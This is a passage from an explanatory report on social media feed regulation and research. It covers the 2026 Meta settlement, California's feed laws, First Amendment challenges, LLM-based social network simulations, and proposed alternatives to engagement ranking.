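Meta and Google disputed that the apps had caused Kaley's problems. They blamed a difficult home life and the pandemic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* (2026). FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* reports that they also questioned whether "social media addiction" is a valid scientific concept. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous, but California doesn't require unanimity in civil cases.

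The verdict is weak evidence about feeds in general. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and this one heard about a single person. The jury can be right about Kaley even if the average effect of social media is as small as the experiments suggest, since she may have been unusually vulnerable. The verdict also doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of other features. Kaley testified about the "rush" she got from likes and notifications, which an app with a chronological feed could also have given her.

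The jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube but didn't order any change to their apps. That sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and 2,000 awards of that size would total $12 billion. A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies had said they would appeal.

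A second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection in the autumn. The plaintiffs alleged that features such as endless scrolling had kept them hooked, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap disclosed on 2 November that it had settled with two plaintiffs, which ended the trial. So no jury has decided whether Snapchat's design harmed anyone in these cases.

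### Meta's settlement with 47 states

State governments sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its apps to drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*), so the settlement does not establish whether its apps caused harm.

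California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and PPC Land, which examined the court documents, list the main terms for users under 18:

- Meta must block teenagers after two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
- It must also block them between midnight and 6 a.m., although they can still send messages.
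- It must silence most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- It must interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.
- It must hide the numbers of likes and reactions, and stop teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

Only a parent can lift the daily limit, the night-time block or the hiding of like counts.

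The settlement's main requirement on ranking is that Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and let them make it their default. Meta must offer this choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not favour either option. A parent can impose the chronological feed. Meta also promises to maintain and improve its existing measures on unsuitable content. None of the listed terms specifies what the ranked feed may optimise for, so teenagers who keep that feed can still be shown posts ranked for engagement.

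The ranked feed also remains the default, and Instagram's earlier experience with like counts suggests that this probably matters a great deal. The settlement changes the default for like counts but only offers teenagers a choice about ranking. Repeated prompts should still persuade more of them to switch than a setting hidden in a menu would.

A time limit restricts how much harm a feed can do without changing how the feed works. It prevents a teenager from spending a third hour on Instagram but doesn't affect one who spends 90 minutes there, even if every video is about dieting. It also doesn't apply to other companies' apps, so a teenager who spends 90 minutes each on Instagram and TikTok never reaches the limit, and one who does reach it can switch to TikTok.

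Under the states' agreement with Meta, if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent terms, or a law imposes them, the daily limit falls to one hour for each Meta app and two hours in total, and the night-time block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. Neither had joined by early November.

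Meta's payments also depend partly on its competitors. PPC Land adds up the published schedules and finds that Meta must pay about $12.2 billion, most of it over ten years. Meta owes about $5 billion more only if its competitors adopt the limits and the most profitable of them also pay comparable amounts. The regular guaranteed payment to the states is $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate of spring 2026, so the money alone is unlikely to make Meta give up engagement ranking.

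The interruptions may be the most informative part of the settlement. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the interruptions perform, separately for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. If the auditor or the states publish the data, the number of teenagers who stop when interrupted could show how much engagement overstates what they want, as with the suggested breaks discussed earlier.

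### California's laws on personalised feeds

State legislatures have gone further than the settlement by restricting personalised feeds directly. In 2024, New York passed a law that bars platforms from giving minors such feeds without a parent's consent, and California passed a similar one, Senate Bill 976. Once a parent consents, California's law still limits the minor to an hour a day on the feed unless the parent agrees to more, according to *TikTok, Meta та Google судяться з Каліфорнією через закон*, an article on the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA.

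In September 2026 California added a stricter law, Assembly Bill 1709. It bans "addictive" feeds and autoplay for anyone under 16, and parents can't override this. The law is milder than Australia's ban because children can keep their accounts. Both Californian laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

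IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* explains that the newer law defines an addictive feed as one that uses information about a user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise what other users have posted. The definition depends on the data used in the ranking, not on the ranking's objective. A feed that predicted which posts a 15-year-old would call worth their time, and ignored viewing time, would still appear to count as addictive. A list of the country's most-liked posts, identical for every user, would not, even if it were full of outrage. The Commission takes almost the opposite approach, because it would let TikTok keep a personalised feed but change the signals behind it.

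California's definition is easier to enforce than one based on a system's objective. An inspector can check whether two new accounts with different histories get the same feed, but checking what a system optimises for requires access to the company's code, weights and tests. Companies could also evade a ban on optimising for viewing time by using a closely related measure, such as the chance that someone watches to the end.

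The companies have challenged both laws. NetChoice, a trade group, sued over Senate Bill 976 in November 2024. A federal appeals court ruled that NetChoice lacked standing to challenge the rules on feeds for its members, so Google, Meta and TikTok brought their own cases a year later. The court will probably hear arguments in spring 2027. The same companies sued to block Assembly Bill 1709 on 4 November 2026, and no court had ruled on those suits by 6 November.

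The strength of the companies' objections depends partly on what each measure restricts:

| Measure | Interface | Ranking | Access by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's February finding on TikTok | Infinite scroll, breaks | "Adapting" the recommender | No age limit |
| Commission's November finding on TikTok | Controls that are easier to use | Explicit preferences instead of viewing time | No age limit |
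| Meta's settlement | Time limits, notifications, like counts, filters | Optional chronological feed | Special rules under 18 |
| Senate Bill 976 | Certain features | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Under 18 |
| Assembly Bill 1709 | Autoplay | No personalised feed | Under 16 |

### Whether ranking is speech

The companies' main objection to the Californian laws is that choosing and ordering posts is expression protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. TikTok argued in its earlier suit that a state cannot dictate how it builds a feed, just as it cannot tell newspapers what to print. Meta argued that California's logic would require museums to hang their pictures at random. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a related objection to the Los Angeles case. He said that all media try to keep people's attention,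 and he thought the case should never have reached a jury.

The comparison between a recommender feed and a newspaper is only partly convincing, because an editor chooses one front page for everyone and doesn't know which readers lingered over which story. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and gives them what they seem to want.

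X's feed shows how hard it may be to separate ranking based on users' behaviour from ranking that expresses a company's judgement. It relies on users' behaviour, so it resembles the kind of feed that the Court did not rule on, but X's choice of ranking weights is a judgement about what people should see. A company that wants constitutional protection therefore has a reason to emphasise its own role in the ranking.

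Companies also argue that Section 230 protects them from laws regulating recommender systems because users wrote the posts. They could weaken this defence by claiming that recommendations are their own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect the platform when it is sued over them. The companies can reply that Congress wrote Section 230 to protect this kind of editorial choice, and other courts have often agreed.

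The evidence of harm also matters. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies showed small correlations and didn't prove that the games caused aggression. The evidence on feeds is better in that researchers have run large experiments, but most found little or no effect, and hardly any included children. California can argue that the video game law singled out a type of content, while Assembly Bill 1709 applies to personalised feeds on any subject. Courts usually demand less evidence for rules that don't target particular content.

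Meta's settlement avoids these questions because the company agreed to the terms. Jackson reports that some observers think the states won concessions that would be unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to what legislatures can do.

TikTok also objects that Assembly Bill 1709 takes the decision away from parents. Its lawsuit describes a mother who has linked her account to her 15-year-old daughter's, set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that a feed of musicians and science educators suits the girl. Under the law, the mother couldn't allow that feed. The objection is fair against a complete ban but much weaker against Senate Bill 976, which lets parents consent.

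Google says the newer law would "break the systems we've built" to help children find suitable videos, Ortutay reports in *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*. This concern has some basis, since the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment with Meta contained more untrustworthy posts than the ranked ones. But that experiment involved adults, and a platform could still remove unsuitable videos for everyone without using personal information.

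### Checking ages

A platform can apply a rule for under-16s only if it knows which users are under 16. Assembly Bill 1709 requires companies to verify users' ages before giving them the restricted features, so adults who want a personalised feed will have to be checked too. Meta must also apply some form of age check to every user in the states that settled.

The settlement limits how often these checks may mistake a teenager for an adult and so let them use the apps as one. If Meta uses a commercial method, it may misclassify no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds after a year. If it uses its own method, the limits are 7 and 14 per cent at first, then 5 and 10 per cent a year later.

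These targets don't limit how often adults are misclassified as teenagers. A system that classified everyone as a teenager would meet them, and Meta must treat people as teenagers if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days of their opening an account. Stricter checks will force more adults to show an identity document or submit to a face scan to escape restrictions meant for children.

Teenagers will also try to get round the checks, as many under-16s in Australia seem to have done. Meta has agreed to limit repeated attempts, and to use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find the same teenager's other accounts. Enforcing the checks more effectively therefore requires the company to collect and connect more information about its users. The Commission's proposed changes to TikTok's ranking would avoid this problem because they would apply to users of every age.

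## Is the harm a badly specified objective or an inherent tendency?

The European Commission and California have chosen remedies that suit different explanations of the harm. The Commission would keep TikTok's personalised feed but base it more on what users say they want, which makes sense if the harm comes from optimising for the wrong goal. California's newer law bans personalised feeds for under-16s whatever their goal, which makes more sense if changing the goal would not remove the harm.

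In engineering, a misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what designers or users want, so a system that pursues it well gives bad results. People who think the problem goes beyond the objective often call the harm "inherent", but they may mean that it comes from optimisation, from advertising or from people themselves. These explanations imply different remedies, and someone can accept one and reject the others. Sceptics doubt that there is much harm.

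### The case for a better objective

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, sets out the view that engagement is the wrong target and that companies can design a better one. It points out that a recommender has to optimise for something. Telling a news recommender to avoid false stories doesn't tell it which true ones to pick, and telling a social network not to maximise engagement doesn't tell it what to show instead. Critics therefore have to describe a good feed as well as a bad one.

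The paper lists values that a recommender could serve, such as usefulness, well-being and safety, but these conflict. For example, a platform might infer from someone's behaviour that they have a disease, early enough to help, but invade their privacy by doing so. A ranking score needs exact weights, and a list of values doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for another.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose learning from data how strongly each user action indicates value. They treat the value of a post to a user as a hidden quantity, much as psychologists treat intelligence, and infer it from behaviour. This requires an "anchor", one action whose meaning they are sure of. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a post they value.

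A simplified example shows how one button can help interpret other actions. Suppose that people press "See less often" after 2 per cent of clicks on notifications they don't value, and never after clicks on those they do. If they press it after 0.7 per cent of all clicks, 35 per cent of the clicked notifications were unwanted. If they press it after only 0.14 per cent of the clicks that led to a reply, 7 per cent of those notifications were unwanted. A reply is then much better evidence of value than a click.

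Milli and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model to three days of Twitter notifications. They estimated that users valued 65 per cent of the notifications they clicked on, 93 per cent of those they replied to and 95 per cent of those they lingered on for more than 12 seconds. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. An earlier version did not account for people often clicking to find out what something is before they reject it, and its estimate for clicks was only 32 per cent.

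The high figures for replies and lingering are a reason not to use the method on a feed without other evidence. Epstein and colleagues found that people on X often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and people with eating disorders describe watching videos they feel are bad for them. If these users don't press the button, the method may count their attention as value. Milli and colleagues accept that behaviour alone may not be enough, and want platforms to give users richer ways to respond. They checked whether their estimates were plausible, but not whether recommendations based on them served people better.

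### Optimisation and advertising

A better measure might not remove the incentive to change users. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the later version of this theory, a system can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In a feed, recommendations affect tastes, and tastes affect clicks. If a company replaces clicks with answers to "Was this worth your time?", the chain remains, because tastes affect answers too.

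The harm could be inherent in optimisation in the sense that any measure based on people's reactions rewards a system for influencing those reactions. This argument depends on the same conditions as Russell's argument about steering.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, blames how the companies make money. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that they collect data on people's behaviour to sell predictions of it, and that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted by the Canadian writer Stephen Downes, similarly blames third parties who pay for connections between people to influence them. If they are right, a company would drop even an excellent objective once revenue fell.

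### A social network without people

The harm might also come from people, once they can share posts and choose whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with a simulated social network of 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The users' descriptions came from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and included age, income, religion and party.

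The simulation ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, the software picked a user at random, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times and found three familiar problems:

- Users mostly followed their own side. Only about 8 per cent of the links among Democrats and Republicans crossed party lines.
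- A few users got most of the attention. The top tenth had at least three quarters of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts.
- More partisan users were slightly more popular, but the correlations were only 0.11 with followers and 0.09 with reposts. Partisanship therefore explained about 1 per cent of the variation in popularity.

Their explanation is a feedback loop. People repost what provokes them, reposts introduce its authors to new followers, and those followers then see more of the same. They tried six changes to weaken the loop:

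| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, but partisan users became relatively more popular and parties stayed separate |
| Favour posts with few reposts | The most-followed user had 132 followers, with no measurable change in the other two problems |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | About 13 per cent of links crossed party lines and partisan users lost most of their advantage, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
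| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more, with little other change |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. The basic version of their model doesn't show this, because half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts selected for their reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The relevant test is the newest-first version, which had no engagement ranking. The parties still stayed apart, but attention became much less concentrated, so ranking caused much of the inequality in attention in this model.

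The paper also describes the effects of its changes as upper limits, since no real company would go so far. But the ranking changes applied only to the five posts from strangers, and a company could re-rank the whole feed.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Törnberg also co-wrote the most damaging criticism of the simulation, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which used the same framework and changed only the descriptions of the users. The original descriptions said that a user loved any party or politician the survey respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100, and hated any rated 10 or less. With these full descriptions, almost no users followed anyone from the other party.

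The researchers then removed the lines about love and hate, party membership, and past votes, but kept each user's ideology and main political concerns. With the platform unchanged, cross-party links rose towards 21.5 per cent, the share an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the original descriptions gave politics too much weight. A survey records opinions even on questions the respondent hardly cares about, and the language model treats each answer as an instruction. A real Democrat who dislikes Republicans might still follow one for her bread recipes. The simulated Democrats with full descriptions all called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean before meeting any on the platform.

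The researchers don't claim to have found the right version of the descriptions, because none matched all the real data and legislators aren't typical users. But if a few lines of text can largely create or remove the separation between parties, finding that separation in the simulation is poor evidence about how social networks work.

Other simulations are also fragile. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which they could cooperate or cheat. Changing only the layout of a player's description changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. Simulations can also understate conflict. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that models trained to behave well often drift towards agreement when simulating social media.

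Larooij and Törnberg had made some of these criticisms themselves. In a review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they warned that language models stereotype groups and that nobody can see why they behave as they do. They also noted that a simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that it produces the pattern in real life. They present their own results as a starting point for further research.

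Simulated users may still help researchers choose which experiments to run on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study with a co-author at Meta, used 13,835 simulated users to compare ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Adding news to feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human experiment, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This effect is easier to predict than whom people will follow, because anyone who sees more news has more chances to engage with it.

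### The sceptics

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that critics blame feeds for problems with older and deeper causes. He is writing about American politics, where polarisation began to rise decades before social media. Between 1996 and 2016 it rose most among older people, who used social media least. A study of twelve rich countries found that hostility between parties had fallen in half of them over four decades, although social media had spread in all twelve.

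Williams also stresses that people choose much of what they see. Exposure to false and inflammatory material is concentrated in a small group who go looking for it. The political scientist Kevin Munger similarly argues in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that the algorithm matches videos to viewers efficiently, but the demand for those videos already exists.

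These are good reasons to doubt that feeds are the main cause of polarisation, but they don't rule out a contribution. One of Williams's arguments is also weak. He asks why social media would damage mainly the American right when the platforms don't run separate algorithms for liberals and conservatives, but the same software can affect two groups differently. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the For You feed shifted the views of Republicans and independents but hardly those of Democrats.

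Williams accepts that platforms may amplify fringe voices and help radicalise some people, and that nobody can test the effect of removing platforms from a whole society for years. His evidence is also about political attitudes, so it is little help in judging whether people are harmed when their feeds fill up with dieting or self-harm videos.

### What each position predicts

The positions predict different results when a company changes its objective, its source of income or its algorithm:

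| Where the harm comes from | New objective | Subscriptions instead of advertising | No engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong objective | Harm falls | Little change unless the objective changes too | Harm falls, but so do the benefits of ranking |
| Optimisation of people's reactions | The system exploits the new measure | Little change | Harm falls |
| Advertising | The company drops the objective if it costs money | Harm falls | The company brings ranking back |
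| People and networks | Little change | Little change | Most of the harm remains |
| Mostly elsewhere (the sceptics) | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Changing the objective has changed what people see. When Facebook stopped counting angry-face reactions in its ranking, users saw less misinformation and stayed just as active. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings, two of which produced small but statistically significant reductions in polarisation. These results support the view that the harm comes from a badly specified objective, but none of the five rankings detectably improved well-being.

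The evidence that optimisation rewards a system for changing its users' tastes comes mostly from simulations. Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" shows that a well-meant objective can go wrong, because it rewarded arguments by giving comments a high value. But an objective can reward arguments without the system changing anyone's tastes.

No experiment has changed only how a platform makes money. The closest evidence is from Bluesky, where Brady and colleagues built an engagement-ranked feed that sold no advertising, and it still amplified outrage. Advertising is therefore not necessary for the effect, but it could still explain why feeds like this are so common, because the researchers were imitating commercial platforms.

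Some harm seems to occur without ranking, as at colleges that got Facebook before it had a news feed. But Twitter's ranking showed the same users considerably angrier posts than a chronological feed did, so users and their networks can't be the whole explanation.

Most experiments have found small average effects, as the sceptics expect. Their claim that users simply get what they look for is less convincing, because TikTok test accounts that lingered on mental health videos received more than twice as many of them as accounts that made the same kinds of searches but didn't linger.

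### Rewards that ignore changes in the user

If the trouble lies in optimisation, one solution is to stop rewarding a system for changing its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain how to do this without deciding which tastes are good. They call things like a person's tastes and political beliefs "delicate", because they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what they should be.

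The method has three steps. The designer chooses a default, such as a feed of random items, and estimates how the user's tastes would develop under it. Training then scores each recommendation as if the user had those default tastes. In simplified form,

reward = Σₜ r(aₜ, z̄ₜ)

where aₜ is the recommendation at step t, r is the reward for it, and z̄ₜ stands for the tastes the user would have had by then under the default. Ordinary training uses the tastes the user actually has.

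In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, steering earned 62 clicks and serving the user's current tastes earned 50. Suppose the user's tastes would not have changed by default, and with those tastes they would have clicked on only 30 per cent of the last 80 items in the steering plan. Judged by those tastes, steering scores 6 + 24 = 30, so the system serves the user's current tastes and the company gives up 12 real clicks.

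The new objective still allows people's tastes to change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person stands in the way. An ordinary system pushes the person into a river. One trained with the new objective takes the long way round, but if the person has already fallen in by accident, it uses the free path. Similarly, a feed could recommend poker to someone who had picked up the game from a friend, but would gain nothing by creating that interest itself.

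The researchers tried the method on the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' study. Three ways of setting the default all slowed the change in readers' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster.

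Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless. If the article a reader finds most interesting today would also radicalise them, the system will still recommend it. It will also keep sending heart disease videos to someone who already worries about their heart, because exploiting an existing anxiety doesn't require changing the person.

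This would also be hard to do in practice. In a simulation, the researchers can look up each user's tastes, but a company would have to measure real users' tastes and beliefs. It would also have to predict how these would have developed under a feed the user never saw, which experiments can't establish beyond a single step without further assumptions.

### Subscriptions and feeds that users choose

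Subscription funding weakens the link between viewing time and income. A service that charges £10 a month earns the same from a subscriber who watches for five hours as from one who watches for fifty, if both renew. An advertising-funded service can show the fifty-hour viewer about ten times as many advertisements.

A subscription service still has to persuade people to renew. If heavy viewers renew more often, its engineers have a reason to pursue viewing time. Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that such services must maximise retention and that current recommenders handle long-term outcomes poorly. Pursuing retention can also reward steering users, so a company that gives up advertising to avoid one problem could make steering worse.

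Removing advertisements might not change the rest of the feed either. According to the same paper, platforms often use separate recommenders for advertisements and posts, with different objectives. Removing advertisements also wouldn't stop a company from misreading its users' behaviour.

Letting users choose their own ranker takes the decision away from the company. Bluesky offers a choice of feeds, and on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, people can join one whose rules they like. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, whose ranker lets people set weights for values such as caring, give two reasons why a platform's central decisions suit some users badly. Some people want to avoid misinformation, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so that they can discuss it. Platforms have also removed posts in which members of minorities quoted the abuse they had received,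 because moderators mistook the quotations for hate speech.

A ranker of this kind also avoids the incentive to change users, provided that users set the weights themselves. It scores a post by its content, so the score doesn't rise if the reader clicks on the post or comes to like it. If the software learns the weights from clicks, the incentive returns.

The main weakness of user choice is that few people use the controls. Choice also doesn't remove hostility that people want. For example, ranking Twitter feeds by users' stated preferences kept most attacks on the other side. Independent rankers also cost money to run, and any funded by advertising will compete for attention much as the platforms do.

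### Who decides what is good for a user?

Replacing engagement with any other objective invites the charge of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. If someone watches two hours of celebrity gossip every evening, a critic may ask what right an engineer has to decide that they should see something better.

Part of the answer is that engineers already make such decisions. X gives a reply the weight of ten likes, and its users didn't choose that weighting. Engagement ranking therefore doesn't simply give people what they choose, but that doesn't justify every alternative. A company that ranks by its own idea of civility should still explain its reasons to its users.

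Many proposed changes aren't paternalistic. If a woman asks for fewer dieting videos and the feed follows her request instead of her viewing time, it is doing what she wants. A platform that stops recommending a false rumour about a teacher is protecting the teacher, not the reader.

The charge is more serious when someone has considered the matter and still wants the material. Stray, Halevy and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for dieting videos and whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder. If research indicates that such videos harm people with that illness, the platform has to decide whether to refuse. The illness may be behind the request, and the possible harm is severe. But the platform may have guessed wrong, and guessing means inferring a medical condition that the person never disclosed.

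A reasonable compromise is to stop recommending such videos while leaving them available through search, and to tell the person why. The platform could also let people decide in advance. For example, someone could block dieting videos in a calm moment, and the block would take a day to lift. For young children, someone else has to decide, and people disagree about whether that should be parents, companies or the state.

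Trying to reduce hostility between political parties raises a different problem, because some people have good reasons to dislike a party. Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy. The participants in their experiment had agreed to take part, but a platform that used the same ranking on everyone would be deliberately changing political attitudes without asking. Engagement ranking may change those attitudes too, but a company bears more responsibility when it aims at a particular change.

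It also matters who draws up the list of values. Stray, Halevy and colleagues started from existing lists, then consulted about 40 people from companies, universities and other organisations in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. This is a sensible start, but these people are not typical users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer to let users set the weights, and warn that a platform or government could use the same method to force its values on a population.

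Even if users can choose their ranker, someone has to set the default, and many people will keep it, as many did when Instagram let them hide like counts. A company could make its default easier to defend by publishing the ranker's weights and letting a random sample of users try two versions for a month each before choosing one, though this test would give no say to others affected by the ranking, such as the teacher in the rumour.
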